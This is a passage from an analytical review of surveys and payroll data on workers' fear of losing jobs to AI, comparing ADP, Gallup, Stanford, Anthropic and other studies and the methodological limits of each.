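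SHRM describes these jobs as complex but built on "routinized" tasks. That would preserve the old link between routine work and exposure, but it stretches the meaning of "routine". In 2003, programming a computer was a standard example of work that computers could not do, and analysing investments was the kind of problem-solving they made more valuable. If we call such tasks routine once a machine can do them, the economists' prediction becomes true by definition and can't be used to identify in advance which jobs are at risk.

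The payroll company ADP found what looks like the opposite when it surveyed more than 39,000 workers in 36 countries and territories in July and August 2025 (Northup, Hayes and Richardson, 2026, *Today at Work*). Only 22 per cent strongly agreed that their job was safe from elimination, a share that had hardly changed since 2024 (Hayes and Northup, 2026, *Job insecurity*).

ADP separated repetitive work from other kinds by asking each respondent to choose one of three descriptions. Knowledge workers have some freedom to use their expertise "to create something new", skilled task workers use expertise to solve similar problems each day, and repetitive task workers do similar repetitive tasks each day. The table shows the share of each group who strongly agreed that their job was safe.

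| Sector | Knowledge workers | Skilled task workers | Repetitive task workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sectors | 30% | 18% | 16% |
| Finance and insurance | 39% | 20% | 17% |
| Technology services | 32% | 17% | 16% |
| Information | 29% | 17% | 11% |
| Transportation and warehousing | 27% | 17% | 16% |
| Manufacturing | 28% | 15% | 12% |

The kind of work people do affects how safe they feel much more than their sector does. Warehousing and manufacturing are among the sectors where workers feel least safe. But warehouse workers in repetitive jobs feel exactly as safe as workers in repetitive jobs everywhere, so warehousing ranks low largely because it employs more of them. In manufacturing, all three groups are slightly below average. The lowest figure in the table is for workers in repetitive jobs in the information sector, which includes publishing and media.

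Press coverage blurred the distinction between workers' industries and the type of work they do. The headline of *Only one in five workers feel like their jobs are safe* (Burleigh, 2026) also names manufacturing and warehouse workers among the most worried. The article compares repetitive workers in manufacturing, 12 per cent of whom feel their jobs are safe, with knowledge workers in finance, at 39 per cent. Knowledge workers in manufacturing, at 28 per cent, are closer to knowledge workers in finance than to repetitive workers in their own industry.

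Given the MIT results, it is surprising that skilled task workers, who spend their days solving problems, feel hardly safer than repetitive workers. The reason may be that they solve similar problems, which a worker could also call routine, whereas the MIT survey covered complex ones. ADP's three options also exclude each other, so someone who does repetitive work and also solves hard problems had to choose one description. ADP's figures therefore can't show whether that combination goes with confidence, as it did in the MIT survey.

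ADP's figures do not conflict with those of Jacobs, because ADP asked whether a job was safe from elimination for any reason, while Jacobs asked only about AI and automation. An analyst may think AI is quite likely to replace her within ten years and still feel safer this year than a packer who worries about a lost contract, a site closure or a cheaper recruit. Rank also matters, since 35 per cent of top executives feel safe, compared with 18 per cent of staff who manage nobody. That gap is larger than the one between knowledge workers and repetitive workers, and ADP does not show how much of the gap between those two groups is due to rank.

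### What has happened to jobs so far

Hartley and colleagues tested workers' fears against data on job advertisements and on people moving out of work. They compared occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, using this equation:

$$y_{ot} = \alpha_o + \delta_t + \beta\,(D_o \times \text{Post}_t) + \varepsilon_{ot}$$

Here $y_{ot}$ is an outcome, such as the number of job advertisements, for occupation $o$ in month $t$. $\alpha_o$ is the usual level for that occupation, and $\delta_t$ is the effect of anything that happened to all occupations in that month, such as a rise in interest rates. $D_o$ is the occupation's exposure to AI, $\text{Post}_t$ is 1 from December 2022 onwards and 0 before, and $\varepsilon_{ot}$ is the unexplained remainder. If AI has reduced hiring, advertisements should have fallen more in exposed occupations after the release, which would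 make $\beta$ negative. The method assumes that outcomes in all occupations would otherwise have moved in parallel.

To make $\beta$ easier to interpret, Hartley and colleagues converted exposure into the share of workers expected to use AI. A share ten percentage points higher was associated with 2.7 per cent fewer job advertisements and a rise of 0.14 percentage points in the monthly chance that an employed person becomes unemployed, which is normally about 1.1 per cent. Neither effect is distinguishable from zero. They conclude that job losses have not borne out workers' fears.

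The evidence is weaker than this suggests. The margins of error exclude a drop in advertisements of more than about 8 per cent and a rise in the monthly unemployment risk of more than 0.37 points. But a rise of 0.37 points from a base of 1.1 would be a one-third increase, which most people would call serious. The data on advertisements also stop in February 2025, before most respondents had answered the question about job loss, and their forecasts extended as far as 2028. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether workers are wrong or just early.

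One of their checks also gave a different result. When they replaced the Eloundou scores with scores from the AI company Anthropic, which draw on actual use of its model Claude, ten points more expected use was associated with 11 per cent fewer advertisements, a clear effect. They give this result little weight because firms under pressure to cut costs may adopt AI for that reason, and the scores would then reflect the pressure rather than the effect of AI.

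The main evidence on the other side concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million Americans a month, up to June 2026. They found no sign of general job losses. Employment in their sample grew by about 6 per cent after November 2022, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

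Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. This shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in others, so the gap comes from reduced hiring rather than dismissals. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Where they mostly use it to help with tasks, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers.

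The Stanford researchers suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, and supports tacit knowledge, which comes with practice. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge, while experienced staff in the same occupation also have much tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge, which Polanyi described as what people know but cannot tell, may still protect a job, but job titles are no longer a reliable guide to who has that protection.

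Education is the weak point. The next table compares employment growth since November 2022 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, after adjusting for their other features. The sample of firms is slightly different from the one used for the 19 per cent figure.

| Adjusted for | Ages 22–25, difference in points | Margin of error | Ages 35–40, difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | ±7 | +0.1 |
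| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | ±8 | −1.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | ±9 | +1.5 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | ±10 | +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | ±11 | +1.4 |

Adjusting for the share of graduates halves the gap and leaves it indistinguishable from zero. Young graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI replaces what universities teach, it harms graduates because of their education, and adjusting for the share of graduates removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

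The timing of the decline is also disputed. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* dates it to before generative AI could have caused it, and the Stanford data also show trends diverging around the pandemic. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, reply that exposed young workers had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall took them below it. They also acknowledge that the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, mentions other researchers who found similar effects on the hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and the United Kingdom.

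The Stanford study and the one by Hartley and colleagues conflict less than their summaries suggest. Both found little or no rise in people losing jobs. Hartley and colleagues did not separate workers by age, and workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the Stanford sample, so even a steep fall in their hiring would barely change an occupation's total.

Workers fear losing the jobs they have, but if the Stanford interpretation is right, the harm so far has fallen on people who were not hired. Surveys of workers don't include these people, much as surveys about robots don't include the young Germans who would once have found factory jobs.

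### Why managers may matter

Gallup has asked American employees in four waves between 2023 and early 2026 how likely they are to lose their job within five years because of new technology, automation or AI. Makridis, in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, reports that 3 to 4 per cent answered "very likely" in most waves. In early 2026, 19 per cent answered "somewhat" or "very likely". (This is a share of people, and should not be confused with the average risk of 20 per cent that Hartley and colleagues found.)

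Gallup asks the same question repeatedly, so it can track fear over time. Workers in occupations with more exposure to generative AI were more afraid than others, and this gap began to widen in the first quarter of 2026. People who use AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear losing their jobs as people who use it a few times a month or a year.

Exposure leaves much of workers' fear of displacement unexplained, and Makridis also examines how managers treat people. Employees who strongly agreed that they felt respected at work, or that their organisation cared about their wellbeing, were 6 to 7 points less likely to fear displacement. This difference was concentrated among frequent AI users and was small among people who rarely used AI. Frequent use raised fear by 6.8 points less among people who felt most respected, and by 11.1 points less among those who felt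 that the organisation cared.

Makridis compared each worker's answers with the same worker's earlier answers, so a naturally anxious temperament can't explain the result. But something that changed during the period could. A rumour of redundancies, for example, would make people feel both less cared for and less secure. Workers who felt secure because their firm had plenty of orders would then seem to feel secure because of their managers, and telling staff that they matter would do little good in a firm that was about to cut jobs.

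Makridis also found that when workers came to see displacement as at least somewhat likely, their engagement fell by 0.20 standard deviations and they became 4.1 percentage points more likely to be looking for another job. Employers can therefore lose staff because of fear of AI before the technology has replaced anyone.

### How heavy users can be both more afraid and more hopeful

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) analysed open-ended interviews with 80,508 Claude users, one in five of whom voiced concern about losing work to AI. It measured an occupation's exposure by the share of its tasks for which people already use Claude. For every 10 percentage points of additional exposure, the share of users who saw their own job under threat was 1.3 points higher. That share was three times as high in the most exposed quarter as in the least exposed. Early-career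 users were much more worried than senior ones.

The link between fear and speed was U-shaped. Users whose work had become much faster and users whom AI had slowed down were both more afraid than those who had noticed little change. The users who had been slowed down included artists and writers who found the tools too rigid for their own work but still expected AI to take their customers.

In April 2026 Anthropic began a second survey that asked direct questions, and linked about 9,700 sets of answers to records of how those people used Claude. It calculated the share of each person's sessions in which they handed over a task with little further input. People who delegated more thought that AI could already do more of their work and would do more still in a year. Yet they were more likely to expect AI to improve their pay, their job security, their chance of finding a new job, and the meaning,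 autonomy and human contact in their work. The link was strongest for pay and finding a new job.

Both results can hold because exposure belongs to an occupation and delegation is a habit of the individual. Hope and fear are also not opposite ends of one scale, and in the Spanish survey of 2018 and 2019 they were almost unrelated. Invented figures for four groups of 100 users show how this works:

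| Group | Expect AI to help their job security | Expect harm | Expect neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers who delegate little | 15 | 10 | 75 |
| Teachers who delegate a lot | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Programmers who delegate little | 25 | 30 | 45 |
| Programmers who delegate a lot | 40 | 30 | 30 |

Programmers are more exposed to generative AI than teachers and three times as likely to expect harm from it. Within each occupation, people who delegate a lot to AI are more likely to expect a benefit. Whether a study links AI to fear or to hope therefore depends on whether it compares occupations or individuals' delegation habits.

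Anthropic's second analysis recorded only whether a person expected a positive effect, so it grouped people who expected harm with those who expected no effect. The published result would be the same if more of the programmers who delegate a lot expected harm and correspondingly fewer expected no effect. Heavy delegators may be more hopeful than other users, or they may have stronger opinions in both directions.

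Workers' expectations may also depend on who keeps the gains from AI. Managers were 23 per cent of respondents in the second survey, and most of the management group in the first were entrepreneurs using Claude to build a business. An entrepreneur who delegates half their work to AI keeps the savings, but whether an employee who does the same benefits depends on the employer. Among interviewees who named a beneficiary, 80 per cent of senior professionals said they personally gained from AI, compared with 60 per cent of early-career workers.

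Anthropic acknowledges that enthusiasts may both delegate more and expect more. Adjusting for how long people had used Claude hardly changed the result, but new users can be enthusiasts too. The company also has an interest in the finding that people who rely on its product most are the most optimistic.

ADP also found that frequent AI users are more likely to feel that their jobs are safe, while Gallup and Hartley and colleagues found that they are more afraid. A poll by the Economic Innovation Group pointed the same way as ADP's. The questions explain a good part of this:

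| Survey | What workers judged | Period | Main answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, second survey | Losing the job for any reason | 1 year | 10% say likely or very likely |
| Hartley and colleagues | Losing the job to generative AI | 2 years | Average chance of 20% |
| SHRM | The employer eliminating the job because generative AI made it obsolete | 5 years | Most say 10% or less |
| Gallup | Losing the job to new technology, automation or AI | 5 years | 19% say somewhat or very likely |
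| Jacobs | AI or automation replacing the job | 10 years | 37% say at least somewhat likely |
| ADP | The job being safe from elimination | None given | 22% strongly agree |

The surveys that asked about job loss caused by AI found that AI users worry more. ADP's survey did not mention AI, so its answers reflect how secure people feel in general, and the staff who use AI most may be those with better jobs. Anthropic's respondents also considered all causes of job loss. Only 38 per cent of those who expected to lose their job blamed AI, and they made up about 4 per cent of the whole sample.

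Respondents worried far more about others than about themselves. Over a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose their job within a year above 60 per cent. Payroll records also show young workers being affected, but much less severely than respondents feared. Fewer young people are being hired into jobs exposed to AI, but no more of them are leaving.

Neither Anthropic survey provides much evidence about routine or physical work. About 30 per cent of the people in the second survey had computer or mathematical jobs, which make up 4 per cent of American employment. Only 12 per cent were women, and few worked in transport, catering or construction. Anthropic also excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions during the roughly three-week period from which it drew its records, so the sample would miss people who had already given up on Claude, such as a translator who lost her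 clients to AI.
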